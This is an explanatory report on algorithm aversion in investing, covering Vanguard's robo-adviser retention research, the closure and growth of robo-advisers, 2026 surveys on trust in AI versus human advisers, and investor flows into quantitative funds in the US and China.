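In Vanguard's records, high-retention advisers spent 133 minutes a year with each client, compared with 115 for low-retention advisers. The difference came from meetings that the advisers scheduled. Low-retention advisers gave their clients more time than high-retention ones only when markets were bad, and by then some clients had already decided to leave. Clients of low-retention advisers also spent more time on the service's website, 467 minutes a year compared with 401. Because clients were assigned to advisers almost at random, these gaps probably reflect differences between the advisers rather than the clients. But the extra meetings may not be the reason clients stayed, since an adviser who calls more often may also explain things better.

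### Why the first version blamed discomfort

The 23% cut in good times could come from less discomfort or from less pessimism. To separate the two, the 2023 version examines clients enrolled for longer than the median. In this model, as in Antoniou's, each new return reduces the weight of the initial belief, so pessimism should eventually wear off, while discomfort lasts as long as the client stays.

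Among these experienced clients, a falling market had no significant effect on departures. The researchers took this as a sign that the clients had learned the service's true quality and that their initial beliefs no longer mattered. Having a high-retention adviser still cut departures by 21%, from 5.00% to 3.94% a year. If pessimism had gone and most of the 23% effect remained, most of that effect must have come from discomfort. Rossi's slides explicitly rank ongoing discomfort above pessimism.

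The 2025 results weaken this argument. When the researchers used clients' own returns, departures among experienced clients rose by 0.139 percentage points after a bad month, nearly as much as the 0.157 points among newer clients. And if even the less confident clients gave their initial beliefs as much weight as 12 years of returns, those beliefs would still have a weight of about 85% after two years in the service. The data cover only four years and three months, so pessimism had little time to wear off.

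The 2025 version does not estimate pessimism. It assumes that every client began with a correct expectation of the service's average return, so an adviser can affect clients only through their discomfort and uncertainty. It finds that moving from a low-retention to a high-retention adviser is worth as much to a client as a one-off payment of 9.6% of initial wealth. Improving only the client's comfort would be worth 8.9%, and improving only confidence would be worth 0.4%. Because the model leaves out pessimism, some of the gain it attributes to comfort may come from reducing pessimism.

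The fuller model also finds no net dislike of the service. Clients of low-retention advisers behaved as if being enrolled were worth an extra 0.396% a month on top of its returns, and clients of high-retention advisers as if it were worth 0.421%. The difference is 0.3% a year, about the same as the fee. But even the lower figure is nearly 4.8% a year, which is implausibly high as a measure of how much people enjoy a service that costs 0.3%. The researchers suggest that it may reflect help with taxes and planning, or hopes of higher returns than the record justified. Inertia is another likely cause, because the model has no cost of leaving and so can't distinguish clients who never get round to leaving from those who are happy to stay.

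### Whether this is aversion to an algorithm

Every client in the study had a portfolio run by software and access to a human adviser, so the estimates compare better human advisers with worse ones. Good advisers might reduce departures just as much if they also chose the investments. Greig and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2025 version, which describes the effect as the value of human skills that remains after automation. The study also has no comparison group with human-run portfolios, so it can't show whether losing 4% or 5% of clients a year is high.

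The reaction to losses is hard to interpret for a related reason. In the model, the client judges the software by comparing its return with that of an alternative that pays a steady return. In practice, these portfolios mostly moved with the market. The market's return and the client's age together explained over 71% of the variation in monthly returns. A client who left in a bad month would have lost about as much in another mix of shares and bonds, so the loss was weak evidence of the software's quality. An adviser who persuaded the client to stay may have been calming a fear of falling markets, which existed long before robo-advisers.

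Clients' stated reasons for leaving suggest a wish for control. Vanguard had exit interviews for more than 95% of those who left. Of these, 29% wanted to manage their own money, 8% had moved their assets elsewhere, and 6% disagreed with the investment philosophy. Clients of low-retention advisers were more likely to cite self-management or disagreement, while clients of high-retention advisers more often cited cost or performance. Clients of low-retention advisers were also 50% more likely to keep a self-directed Vanguard account after leaving, which suggests that they were unhappy with the service rather than the company. But investors who want to make their own decisions would presumably leave a human fund manager too.

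Leaving may have cost clients money, as it would if they were undervaluing the automated service. After fees, clients in the service earned 0.21 percentage points a month more than self-directed investors, or about 2.5 points a year. But some of the self-directed investors held only cash while share prices mostly rose, so a client who left and kept a similar portfolio would have given up much less.

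The sample probably understates aversion in the wider population, because people who strongly dislike automated investing would not have enrolled. It also consists of older, fairly wealthy people who had trusted Vanguard for years. The data end in March 2018, well before ChatGPT, and do not cover a crash like that of 2008. Greig works for Vanguard and Utkus did until 2020. This gave the researchers access to unusually good data, but the company sells human advice as part of the service.

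### Who benefits from automated advice

Rossi and Utkus (2024), in *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising*, studied how joining the same Vanguard service affected more than 55,000 people who signed up between 2015 and 2017. The share of their wealth in index funds rose from 46% to 81%, the share in international funds rose from 11% to 31%, and cash fell from 19% to 2%. Their portfolios became less risky, and expected returns fell slightly. The Sharpe ratio, the return above the safe rate divided by its volatility, rose by 16.1%. Clients also saved about six hours a year, which Rossi and Utkus value at $450. The average annual cost of the funds fell from 0.23% to 0.10%, but the advisory fee of up to 0.30% more than cancelled that saving.

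Clients who had held few shares, diversified little internationally or paid high fund fees had the most to gain from the service, and they were the most likely to join and the least likely to leave. This is consistent with people judging the service roughly by what it does for them, and it is evidence against treating every departure as prejudice against automation. Rossi and Utkus call their results descriptive rather than causal, because the clients chose to sign up and may have been about to change their portfolios anyway.

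An earlier field study, *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (D’Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2019), found more uneven benefits from a tool that an Indian brokerage offered its customers for choosing a mix of shares. The tool helped customers who owned few different shares, and they went on to hold a wider range, but it did not help those who were already diversified. Unlike Vanguard's software, it only recommended trades, and the customer had to place each one. A diversified customer who ignored the tool was judging its value reasonably.

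Bianchi and Brière (2024), in *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions*, studied a service that falls between those two, in the savings plans that French companies offer their employees. Brière works for Amundi, the asset manager that ran the plans. From August 2017, a program proposed a portfolio and put it in place if the employee accepted. It then emailed the employee whenever the portfolio drifted too far from its target, and the employee could approve the correction or ignore it.

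By November 2018 the service was open to 646,884 employees. Of these, 189,918 began signing up and only 14,635 (2.3%) subscribed. This looks much more like rejection of a machine than anything in the Vanguard data, but employees had to pay for the service themselves, and anyone who saw the proposed portfolio could copy it without subscribing. The plans offered no human adviser as an alternative, so the low take-up may reflect reluctance to pay for any advice. Rossi and Utkus cite a study by Bhattacharya and colleagues in which very few German households followed unbiased advice that would have benefited them.

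Subscribers to the French program logged in about 0.28 more times a month, on an average of one, whereas Vanguard's clients spent less time on their investments after joining. The difference makes sense, because the French program needed its clients' approval and Vanguard's didn't. The French subscribers' returns rose by about 2.6 percentage points a year relative to those of people who had started the process and declined. Part of the gain came from holding more shares, and nearly half came from rebalancing more consistently afterwards. These are realised returns over less than four years, and the subscribers had chosen to join, so the long-run benefit may be smaller.

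Subscribers rebalanced after about 44% of the alerts. In the two bear markets of the period, October to December 2018 and February to March 2020, they did so after only 22.5%, compared with 48% at other times. After share prices fall, an alert generally recommends buying more shares, just when many people least want to. When subscribers did rebalance, they followed the program's recommendation about 85% of the time, and this rate did not change significantly in bear markets. A human adviser recommending the same purchase would probably have met some of the same reluctance to rebalance.

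Leaving rebalancing decisions to clients reduced their returns very little on average. Subscribers earned a cumulative return of 12.61% by June 2021, and would have earned 12.85% if the program had rebalanced automatically. But for the 5% of subscribers who lost most by keeping control, automatic rebalancing would have added at least 2.9 percentage points a year.

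## The growth and closure of robo-advisers

Because firms decide whether to close robo-advisers, closures are less direct evidence of what clients think than clients' own decisions to leave. Between 2023 and early 2026, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, UBS, U.S. Bank and Charles Schwab each gave up all or part of a robo-adviser, and some people in the industry concluded that clients prefer human advisers. Yet the largest surviving services kept growing. Low fees, the cost of finding clients and changes in strategy explain most of the closures at least as well as distrust does, although households say in surveys that they trust human advisers far more than AI.

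### From start-ups to brokerage products

Betterment and Wealthfront led the first generation of robo-advisers in the early 2010s. Their software used a short questionnaire to match clients to portfolios. They charged 0.25% of assets a year or less, while human advisers usually charged 1%, according to Ben Henry-Moreland and Michael Kitces's InvestmentNews article *Schwab's decision to shut down Intelligent Portfolios Premium analyzed* (2026). Wealthfront's *Building For The Long-Term Together* (2026) reports that the company's first automated account, launched in 2011, held $79.5 million within a year.

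Established firms then built or bought their own versions. Vanguard opened its hybrid service in 2014, and Schwab followed with an automated service in 2015 and a hybrid one in 2017. Several purchases went badly. Morningstar (2025) recounts that Northwestern Mutual bought LearnVest in 2015 and shut it in 2018, and that BlackRock bought FutureAdvisor in 2015 and sold its consumer business in 2023. UBS agreed to buy Wealthfront but abandoned the deal in September 2022.

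Most surviving services added human advisers for clients with larger balances. Morningstar found only one fully automated provider left by January 2025. This was probably Wealthfront, since Morningstar's profile of the company mentions planning tools but no human advisers.

### How much money the services hold

Most providers don't report their robo-advisers' assets separately. *Robo-Advisor AUM by Provider* (2026) appears on a website that can earn commissions when readers sign up for services, but it takes its figures from Form ADV, the disclosure that investment advisers file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The table uses those filings for every provider except Wealthfront, whose figure comes from the quarterly results in Wealthfront (2026), and Vanguard's automated accounts, whose total comes from The Daily Upside's *Vanguard’s Altruist Deal May Shake Up Robo-Advice*.

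| Service | Access to a human adviser | Assets |
|---|---|---|
| Wealthfront | No | $51.7 billion (April 2026, excluding cash accounts) |
| Vanguard Digital Advisor | No | More than $30 billion (2026) |
| Schwab Intelligent Portfolios | No | No separate figure |
| Betterment | In a premium tier | $69.5 billion (February 2026, both tiers) |
| SoFi | Yes | $2.0 billion (March 2026) |
| Fidelity Go | On balances above $25,000 | No separate figure; one of seven programs with $1,370 billion in total |
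| Vanguard Personal Advisor | Yes | No separate figure; part of $345 billion in all Vanguard advice programs |

The four separate figures add up to about $153 billion. Morningstar estimates all digital advice at $634 billion to $754 billion in 2024, so even with up to two years of extra growth, the four make up only a fifth to a quarter of that total. The rest must be in automated services whose owners publish no figure, or in hybrid services, which Morningstar includes because its definition of a robo-adviser allows for human advisers.

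Vanguard's advisory business, for example, makes a single filing for all its programs, and the automated accounts hold less than a tenth of the assets in it. Even without Schwab, the filing totals for the providers in the table add up to about $1.8 trillion, 12 times the amount that can be tied to a particular service.

The separate figures have problems too. Betterment also serves employers' retirement plans and independent human advisers, so some of its $69.5 billion may belong to people who have a human adviser. Wealthfront announced in September 2026 that it held more than $100 billion, but that includes cash accounts, which made up 46% of its total in April.

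### How the survivors grew

Wealthfront's advisory assets rose by 39% in the year to April 2026, from $37.1 billion to $51.7 billion. Most of the increase probably came from rising markets. Clients added a net $1.03 billion to advisory accounts in the last three months of that year, up from $0.43 billion in the same quarter a year earlier, but four quarters at the higher pace would account for only 28% of the growth. Some of the new money came from clients' Wealthfront cash accounts, which lost a net $0.48 billion in the same three months.

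Betterment grew partly by taking over accounts that other firms no longer wanted. It announced deals to buy Goldman Sachs's digital investing accounts in April 2024 and Ellevest's automated business in February 2025. Betterment now reports more than $70 billion in assets and over a million customers. The Goldman accounts moved to another robo-adviser, at least at first, so counting closures overstates how many clients left automated advice.

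Robinhood's robo-adviser, which charges 0.25% a year, also passed $1 billion within seven months of its 2025 launch, according to InvestmentNews' *As Schwab shutters hybrid robo* (2025).

### Why banks withdrew

JPMorgan shut its robo-adviser because of weak demand. Morningstar dates the closure to December 2023, and InvestmentNews to 2024. UBS and U.S. Bank closed theirs in 2025. The Daily Upside attributes the retreats by Goldman, JPMorgan and U.S. Bank to thin margins and difficulty in attracting wealthy clients. The median fee in Morningstar's review is 0.25% a year, or $125 for a client with $50,000, which leaves little to cover marketing, compliance and customer service.

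Wealthfront's accounts show that it spent $10.2 million on marketing in the quarter to April 2025 and $11.2 million in the same quarter of 2026. If it spent at about that rate in between, a year of marketing cost around $43 million. The number of clients rose by 194,000, so marketing cost roughly $220 per additional client. Advisory fees brought in about $72 a year per client, so they would take three years to cover that amount even if the company had no other costs. The cost per new client is lower than $220, because some new clients replaced those who left.

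Wealthfront can afford this because it earns more from cash than from advice. In the quarter to April 2026, cash accounts produced $63.4 million of revenue and advisory accounts $26.2 million. Together, they brought in about $248 a year per client, enough to repay the marketing in 11 months. EMARKETER's *Wealthfront tries to teach a lesson in customer engagement* describes the strategy as using a high-yield deposit account to attract clients who may later invest. However, Insider Monkey's *Wealthfront (WLTH) Tops $100 Billion in Platform Assets* reports that revenue grew by only 1% in the following quarter while assets grew by 12%.

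Brokerages have an easier task, because they can offer a robo-adviser to people who already have an account. They can also earn money from it besides advisory fees. Schwab charges no advisory fee for its automated portfolios, but it keeps 6% to 30% of each portfolio in cash, according to Morningstar, and has an incentive to hold that cash in its own deposit accounts. Vanguard can profit when the software puts clients into Vanguard funds.

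However, access to existing customers can't be the full explanation, because JPMorgan had a huge customer base and still reported weak demand. Of the bank closures, JPMorgan's fits client distrust best. But customers who ignored the service may have wanted to choose investments without paying a fee, or may have had a cheaper robo-adviser elsewhere. Money was still flowing into Wealthfront at the time, so a general dislike of automated portfolios is an unlikely cause of the weak demand.

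UBS's withdrawal is easier to explain without assuming that investors distrusted automated advice. Its service cost 0.75% a year, three times the median, and UBS did not disclose which funds the service used. Morningstar also noted that Sergio Ermotti, who returned as chief executive in 2023, wanted to concentrate on wealthier customers, whereas the previous chief executive had championed mass-market products.

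The product was also narrow. The early services chose and maintained a portfolio but gave little help with taxes, insurance or estate planning, which clients tend to need more as they become wealthier. The surviving services have broadened their range. Wealthfront now offers mortgages and individual shares, and Betterment (2025) announced that retail customers could buy and sell shares and funds themselves. Adding self-directed trading suggests that some customers wanted more control over their money, which is different from wanting a human adviser.

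### Schwab's hybrid tier

Schwab Intelligent Portfolios Premium combined a software-run portfolio with advice from human planners, for $300 upfront and $30 a month. Schwab disclosed in December 2025 that it would close the service in the first quarter of 2026. A spokesperson told InvestmentNews that the company had since given clients other ways to get financial planning. The automated service without planners stayed open.

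Schwab closed the service with human planners and kept the automated one. If clients had turned against software, it would have had more reason to do the reverse. The closure doesn't show that clients prefer machines either, because the automated service charges no fee and the service with planners may have been popular but unprofitable.

Schwab's pricing makes that last possibility plausible. Its original hybrid service charged 0.28% of assets a year, up to $900 a quarter. A client with $479,000, the median balance in the Vanguard study by Greig and colleagues, would have paid about $1,340 a year. Under the later subscription, the same client would have paid $360 a year after the first year, compared with about $1,440 at Vanguard's 0.30% fee. If a planner costs the firm $150,000 a year, it needs more than 400 clients to cover that cost at Schwab's subscription price, but only about 100 clients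 with that balance at Vanguard's.

Henry-Moreland and Kitces argue in InvestmentNews that such low prices left clients with short meetings and planners who kept changing, when people who pay for advice want a lasting relationship with someone who knows them. They conclude that cheap robo-advisers and expensive human advisers can both survive but that services in between struggle. Both write for financial advisers, and Kitces holds a senior post at a wealth-management firm. Vanguard's hybrid service is a clear counterexample, having lasted more than a decade between the two. But it also gives clients with more than $500,000 their own adviser, which supports their point about relationships.

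### Whether "human advisors won"

Schwab's decision prompted Josh Brown, chief executive of Ritholtz Wealth Management, to publish an article headlined "The war is over. Human advisors won." His firm sells human advice, and in 2023 it bought the FutureAdvisor business that BlackRock no longer wanted. His own comments on LinkedIn were milder and placed every firm somewhere between digital and human service.

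The headline is right that robo-advisers did not displace human advisers as early enthusiasts had predicted. Morningstar's total for digital advice in 2024 was about 2% of the $36.8 trillion US retail market, which the research firm Cerulli Associates defines as investors with $100,000 to $5 million. Human advisers hold only part of the rest, because many of these investors manage their own money. But the headline is wrong about the robo-advisers themselves, because the largest are bigger than ever.

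The comparison also assumes that a client of a human adviser has rejected software. Henry-Moreland and Kitces note that many advisers adopted robo-advisers' technology for their own clients, to free up time for planning. Morningstar likewise says that firms can now automate or outsource most portfolio construction, and that advisers add the most value on matters such as tax and insurance. Human advisers have largely kept the client relationship while automating much of the portfolio work, so a client may choose a human adviser for the conversation and still have software choosing the investments.

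In 2026, Vanguard agreed to buy Altruist for more than $4 billion. Altruist holds the assets of independent advisers' clients as a custodian, and its AI platform, Hazel, helps those advisers with financial planning. Ritholtz signed a custody deal with Altruist in 2025. Vanguard said Altruist would continue as a separate business, but consultants told The Daily Upside they expected a simpler version of Hazel to appear in Vanguard's automated service. If it does, software will offer households some of the planning help that has so far distinguished human advisers.

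### What households say about trust

Four surveys on AI and financial advice were published in 2026. Vanguard polled its own investors (Almazora, 2026, *AI financial advice lifts demand for human advisors, says Vanguard*). The accounting firm KPMG ran a survey sponsored by a trade association, the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA) (Randall, 2026, *Investors still want advisors, even as AI expands investment choices*). The other two surveys were by the bank HSBC (Diamant, 2026, *AI is changing how investors research, not who they trust*) and Gallup (Revell, 2026, *Most Americans still trust financial advisors over AI tools*).

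| Survey | Who answered | Views of AI | Views of human advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSBC, June | Affluent US investors | 57% use it for financial tasks; 7% call it the most influential factor in their latest investment decision | 59% credit professionals or institutions with their last investment idea |
| Gallup, August | Americans | 18% use it for financial guidance | Most trust them over AI for major decisions |
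| Vanguard, October | 6,686 Vanguard investors, polled in June | 2% to 6% in each generation have high trust in its guidance | 54% to 63% in each generation have high trust |
| SIFMA and KPMG, October | 2,123 US investors with at least $100,000 | 10% of Gen Z trust it as a primary source of advice, down from 20% in 2025 | 52% of all investors trust them as a primary source, up from 50% |

Vanguard and HSBC sell advice that involves people, and many SIFMA members employ advisers. These sponsors have a commercial interest in the finding that people trust human advisers. Gallup, a polling company that doesn't sell financial advice, got a result in the same direction, so the sponsors' interests probably don't explain the whole gap.

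Vanguard asked about guidance from "conversational AI", meaning chatbots, so a person could give chatbots the lowest rating and still be content with a robo-adviser that holds index funds. The survey also found that 80% to 85% of people in every age group are uncomfortable with AI acting on their behalf. That finding is more relevant to robo-advisers, because rebalancing software acts on a client's behalf, but many respondents may not think of such software as AI.

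Low trust in chatbots is also not necessarily a discount, because users' experience can give them reason to be cautious. Among Vanguard investors who had used AI for financial help, 37% said it had given them wrong or misleading information, 44% could not tell, and 19% were confident that the information was sound. Still, about four in ten users thought chatbots were better than human advisers at avoiding conflicts of interest, which is reasonable given that some advisers earn commissions.

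Vanguard's researchers also found that 32% of AI users said AI had raised the value they place on human advice, while 2.9% said it had lowered it. That is a ratio of 11 to 1, but about two-thirds reported neither change, so the finding is weaker evidence that AI increases demand for advisers than the ratio suggests.

The fall in Gen Z's trust in the SIFMA survey is large but may be imprecise. If the survey had fewer than about 100 Gen Z respondents each year, a drop from 20% to 10% would be within the usual margin for chance. People that young with $100,000 to invest are also unusual. And investors who do not trust AI as a primary source may still use it to check an adviser's recommendations.

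HSBC's figures of 7% and 59% come from different questions, one about what influenced a decision and the other about the source of an idea. Diamant gives no sample size. Among investors with at least $2 million, 67% got their latest idea from professionals or institutions and 16% from AI, which is a fairer comparison. But the 67% combines individual advisers with institutions, whose ideas may reach clients through an app.

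Stated trust is a poor guide to where people keep their money. More than half of Vanguard's investors in every generation say they highly trust human advisers, yet its advice programs together hold about 3% of the roughly $10 trillion it manages. The comparison is crude, because much of that money belongs to institutions and workplace plans, and some clients have an adviser at another firm. But many people who trust advisers evidently don't pay for one. Others who say they distrust AI may leave their savings in a software-run portfolio for years because it is cheap and they already have the account. Vanguard could measure the gap between what people say and what they do by matching the 6,686 survey respondents' answers with their account records.

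## Investor money in quantitative and human-run funds

Robo-advisers mostly put clients into index funds, so their software rarely has to predict which shares will do well. A quantitative fund's model makes that prediction with every trade, and investors pay for it. American mutual-fund investors have rewarded and punished quantitative funds much as they have human-run ones. Some large institutions used to avoid quantitative hedge funds, but by 2026 institutions wanted to add them more than any other kind of hedge fund. Chinese investors rushed into quantitative funds after a year in which the funds beat human stock pickers by a wide margin. Past returns explain most of this demand, so it is weaker evidence of trust in machines than it might appear from the sums invested.

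### What the investor delegates

An index fund also follows rules, but the rules are public and contain no forecast. It buys the shares in an index such as the S&P 500, and its investors expect the market's return minus a small fee. A quantitative fund tries to beat the market. Its investors rely on a model they usually can't inspect to choose shares and time trades, and they accept the risk of doing worse than the index. The popularity of index funds is therefore not evidence that people trust a machine's judgment, since an investor may buy one because no forecaster, human or machine, seems worth the fee.

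Investors in quantitative funds also rely on the people who run the models, because those people decide when to override them. When the shares of small Chinese companies plunged in February 2024, Yanfu Investments left its models alone and expected them to recover, according to Fortune (2024). Other Chinese firms promised their clients stricter risk management.

### How American investors respond to returns

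Chen (2021), in *Essays on Mutual Funds*, compared flows into the two kinds of fund between 2000 and 2019. The sample covers actively managed US mutual funds that invest in US shares. The data company Lipper labels a fund quantitative if its prospectus describes a mathematical model that makes the buying and selling decisions. Funds that use software to narrow the choice but leave the final decision to a manager count as human-run, so many funds in that group also use some quantitative analysis. Investors could learn a fund's type from its prospectus, but some probably never read it.

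The sample contains 217 quantitative funds, which held $173 billion at the end of 2019, and 3,698 other funds, which held $4.2 trillion. Chen expected quantitative funds to attract more sophisticated investors because their methods are harder to understand. Mutual-fund investors generally move money quickly into recent winners but are slower to withdraw it from losers. Sophisticated investors do this less, so flows into and out of quantitative funds should have responded more evenly to good and bad performance.

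They were not. In annual data, the fifth of quantitative funds with the worst returns lost 11.2% of their assets to withdrawals, compared with 11.8% for human-run funds. The best fifth took in 24.8% and 25.8%. Chen then controlled for other differences between the funds, such as size, age and fees, by estimating

flow = c + β·Bottom + δ·return + λ·Top + θ·alpha + controls + e

where return and alpha come from the previous period, Bottom is 1 for funds in the worst fifth by performance, and Top is 1 for funds in the best fifth. The alpha comes from the three-factor model used for the robo-analysts, plus a factor for momentum, the tendency of recent winners to keep winning. The table shows the quarterly estimates, in percentage points of flow.

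| Change in the previous quarter | Quantitative funds | Human-run funds |
|---|---|---|
| Return one point higher | +0.29 | +0.33 |
| Alpha one point higher | +0.69 | +0.64 |
| Fund in the best fifth | +2.60 | +2.57 |
| Fund in the worst fifth | −1.61 | −1.17 |

Suppose a fund's return is 5 percentage points above a middling fund's and its alpha is 3 points higher, which puts it in the best fifth. The estimates imply extra inflows of 6.1% of assets the next quarter, whether the fund is quantitative or human-run. If the fund instead falls short by the same amounts and lands in the worst fifth, the implied outflows are 5.1% for a quantitative fund and 4.7% for a human-run one. None of the differences between the two kinds of fund is statistically significant.

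The last row of the table matters most for algorithm aversion, because Dietvorst and colleagues found that people abandon a model after seeing it make mistakes. The extra penalty for landing in the worst fifth was larger for quantitative funds in all four versions of the regression, which used quarterly or annual data and measured flows in percentages or dollars. But the four versions share the same funds, so they don't independently confirm the result, and the simple comparison of annual withdrawals points slightly the other way. The margin of error is also wide. The penalty for quantitative funds could be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.8 points, and the upper end is more than twice the human-run figure. Chen's data rule out mass withdrawals from quantitative funds that lose money, but not a moderately harsher judgment of them.

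Other research that Chen cites has mixed results. Zhao found no significant difference in flows between quantitative and human-run funds. Abis found that quantitative funds had larger withdrawals in recessions, and interpreted this as a sign that their investors are more sophisticated. The withdrawals could equally be a sign that investors lose confidence in a model when conditions change.

Investors who treated the two kinds of fund alike may have given quantitative funds too much credit. In *Do machines beat humans?*, Miguel and Chen (2021) studied whether good performance lasted, using a slightly larger sample of 270 quantitative funds. Top performers of both kinds tended to fall back, but the reversal was more than twice as large for quantitative funds. A good record was therefore a less accurate guide to a quantitative fund's future performance than to a human-run fund's, and investors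 who weighed records by their accuracy would have responded less to good records from quantitative funds. Poor records were about equally informative for both.

### Why equal sensitivity can hide a discount

Miguel and Chen conclude that investors' preferences are the same for both kinds of fund. Flow-performance sensitivity can't establish that, because it measures only how investors respond to a change in returns. Consider a simpler version of the regression:

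flow = a + b × return

Investors can prefer one of two funds at every level of return even when both have the same b, and that preference would appear as a difference in a. Equal values of a would not rule out a discount either, because flow is measured as a percentage of the money already in a fund. Suppose investors would hold $1 billion in a fund run by a person but only $500 million in the same fund run by a model. If both receive flows of 5%, the first gains $50 million and the second $25 million. The discount stays at one half indefinitely, and the regression shows no difference. People who refuse to own a quantitative fund also never withdraw money from one, so their aversion is missing from the flow data, just as people who dislike automated advice never appeared among Vanguard's clients.

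Quantitative funds made up nearly 10% of the sample's funds in 2019 but held only 4% of its money. Over the whole period, their average size was $718 million, compared with $1,433 million for human-run funds. The medians are closer, at $170 million and $241 million, so a small number of very large human-run funds account for much of the gap in the averages.

Several things besides distrust could keep quantitative funds small. They were about two years younger on average and belonged to smaller fund companies, with less money for advertising and fewer salespeople. Miguel and Chen also cite Zhao's finding that quantitative funds hold smaller and less easily traded shares, which limits how much they can invest without moving prices. The trend doesn't suggest a growing discount either, since quantitative funds took in 8.2% of assets a year on average and human-run funds 5.5%, though the difference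 is not significant at the 5% level.

Chen's regressions of dollar flows give another reason for caution. If percentage flows respond equally and one group's funds are half the size, their dollar flows should respond about half as much. Chen instead found similar dollar responses, about $1.5 million a quarter for each point of return in quantitative funds and $1.3 million in the others. The two results can't both be exactly right, which suggests that the tests are too imprecise to detect even fairly large differences.

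Chen did find differences between the two kinds of fund that don't concern returns. Larger funds received less new money in both groups, but the effect was stronger among quantitative funds. Quantitative funds' next-quarter flows also depended less on the volatility of their past flows. Investors in quantitative funds seemed more sensitive to fees. An annual fee 0.1 points higher was associated with a quarterly flow 0.45 points lower for quantitative funds and 0.11 points lower for human-run ones. Investors may think the models are much alike and choose funds by fee, or they may want compensation for trusting a model. Chen reports the difference in fee sensitivity as highly significant, but if the two estimates are independent, the published t-statistics imply a gap of only about 1.7 standard errors, which is below the usual threshold for significance.

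### Hedge funds and reluctant allocators

Households hold much of the money in mutual funds. Hedge funds, which can borrow and bet on falling prices, raise money from institutions and wealthy people. The institutions' staff interview managers and usually know whether a model makes the decisions, so a source effect is easier to imagine among hedge fund investors than among mutual fund investors.

Harvey, Rattray and colleagues (2017), in *Man vs. Machine*, wrote that in their experience some large allocators shy away from systematic hedge funds altogether, and offered algorithm aversion as a possible explanation. They then compared systematic and discretionary hedge funds from 1996 to 2014, to see whether performance could justify the avoidance. Their measure was the appraisal ratio:

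appraisal ratio = α / σₑ

where σₑ is the volatility of the part of the return that the risk factors don't explain. A fund with an alpha of 4% and unexplained volatility of 8% has a ratio of 0.5. The two kinds of fund had similar ratios. Risk factors also explained more of the discretionary funds' returns, which counts against a common complaint that systematic funds merely package well-known factors.

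An allocator who avoids one of two equally good groups of funds gives up diversification. Suppose both groups have the same alpha and the same unexplained volatility, and so the same appraisal ratio A, and that their unexplained returns are independent. Splitting the money equally keeps the same alpha but divides the unexplained volatility by √2, which raises the ratio to 1.41A. An allocator who refuses systematic funds therefore loses 29% of the attainable ratio, or about 13% if the unexplained returns have a correlation of 0.5.

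The evidence that allocators were averse to systematic funds is much weaker than the evidence on performance. It consists of the researchers' professional experience, with no count of how many allocators avoided these funds or how much money they controlled. Rattray worked for Man Group, which sells systematic funds and would gain if allocators dropped their objections. Similar average performance doesn't prove that allocators were irrational to avoid systematic funds, since they may value a human manager's accountability.

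### What allocators wanted in 2026

More recent surveys show little of whatever reluctance existed in 2017. Goldman Sachs, which lends to hedge funds and handles their trades, reported in *Hedge Funds Have Momentum After Posting Double-Digit Returns Last Year* (2026) that 25% of 317 allocators expected to add to quantitative funds, more than for any other strategy. Discretionary macro funds, whose managers bet on interest rates, currencies and other broad economic trends, came next at 21%. With a sample this size, the four-point gap could easily be chance, so it is safer to conclude that demand for the leading machine-run strategy was at least as strong as demand for the leading human-run one.

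According to *The hedge fund strategies investors desire most in 2026* (Morrell, 2026), quantitative funds received more than 70% of hedge funds' $78 billion in net inflows in 2025, or about $55 billion. They also attracted the most money the year before and were the best-performing category over five years.

Allocators sought out quantitative funds, which gained 10.5% in 2025, but turned away from systematic macro funds and commodity trading advisers. These use automated strategies to trade futures contracts around the world. They gained just 0.5% in 2025, compared with 11.5% for macro funds overall, and were the least popular strategies for 2026. If allocators were judging automation itself, they should have favoured or avoided both kinds of machine-run fund.

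Goldman Sachs attributes demand for quantitative funds mainly to a wish for returns that don't move with shares and bonds, which have tended to rise and fall together in recent years. Interest was strongest among endowments, foundations and family offices, which had traditionally favoured funds that bet on the direction of markets. They bought more to diversify their portfolios than because they believed models forecast better than people. Demand exceeded supply, so inflows may understate how much allocators wanted to invest.

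Demand for hedge funds remained strong in mid-2026. Goldman Sachs' *At the Half* (2026) surveyed 341 allocators with more than $1.5 trillion in hedge funds, and half of them planned to invest more in the second half of the year. For the first time in five years, every major strategy received net inflows. Reuters' *Hedge funds on track for another stellar year on AI boom* (2026) reports that quantitative funds continued to attract strong inflows, while funds that combine several strategies had their largest inflows in five years. Hedgeweek's *AI-fuelled rally puts hedge funds on course for another strong year* (2026) reports that the first half was hard for both human-run and automated macro funds, so the weak results of systematic macro in 2025 do not establish a lasting disadvantage for automated funds.

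### China before the boom

China offers a clearer test because investors there had strong opinions about both kinds of manager and changed them quickly. They used to prefer star managers to computer models, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Quantum Funds Surge in Popularity as AI Outperforms Human Traders* (2026) (the headline's "quantum" should read "quant"). Even so, quantitative funds held 1.08 trillion yuan at the end of 2021. Institutions had supplied about 70% of the industry's money, BNN Bloomberg reported in 2022.

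Confidence suffered in February 2024, when small-company shares fell sharply. Quantitative funds owned many of these shares, and many of their products lost more than 15% in a week, according to New Straits Times (2024). The stock exchanges temporarily barred Lingjun Investment, one of the largest firms, from trading after finding that it had broken the rules on orderly trading. Reuters (2024) reported in July that quantitative funds had lost 8.6% in the first half of the year and that some firms were leaving the business. Tighter supervision and crowded strategies at home were also pushing firms to seek clients abroad (BusinessLIVE, *China’s quant trading funds expand abroad amid competition and scrutiny*, 2024).

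### The rush of 2025 and 2026

One good year reversed this. Chinese long-only quantitative funds, which buy shares without betting on falls, returned 44.7% in 2025, more than 20 percentage points ahead of discretionary managers, according to figures from the brokerage Citic Securities reported in the trade publication Hedgeweek. The industry's assets more than doubled in about a year, to over 2.6 trillion yuan (roughly $384 billion). In May 2026 a leading firm, Ubiquant, raised 2.6 billion yuan for a new fund in under two hours. The Chinese financial site 中财网 reported 6,296 new quantitative products in 2025, 46% of all new hedge funds (*AI量化基金吸金狂潮 规模一年翻逾倍*, 2026).

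Estimates of the lead vary. Data from PaiPaiWang and With Intelligence, reported in an earlier Hedgeweek article, put the average return of long-only quantitative funds at around 35%, just over 10 percentage points ahead of human managers. By either estimate, much of the return came from the market, since the CSI 300 index of large Chinese companies rose 18% that year. Quantitative funds also tend to hold smaller companies than human managers do, so part of their lead may have come from small companies doing well that year, just as their losses in 2024 came from small companies doing badly.

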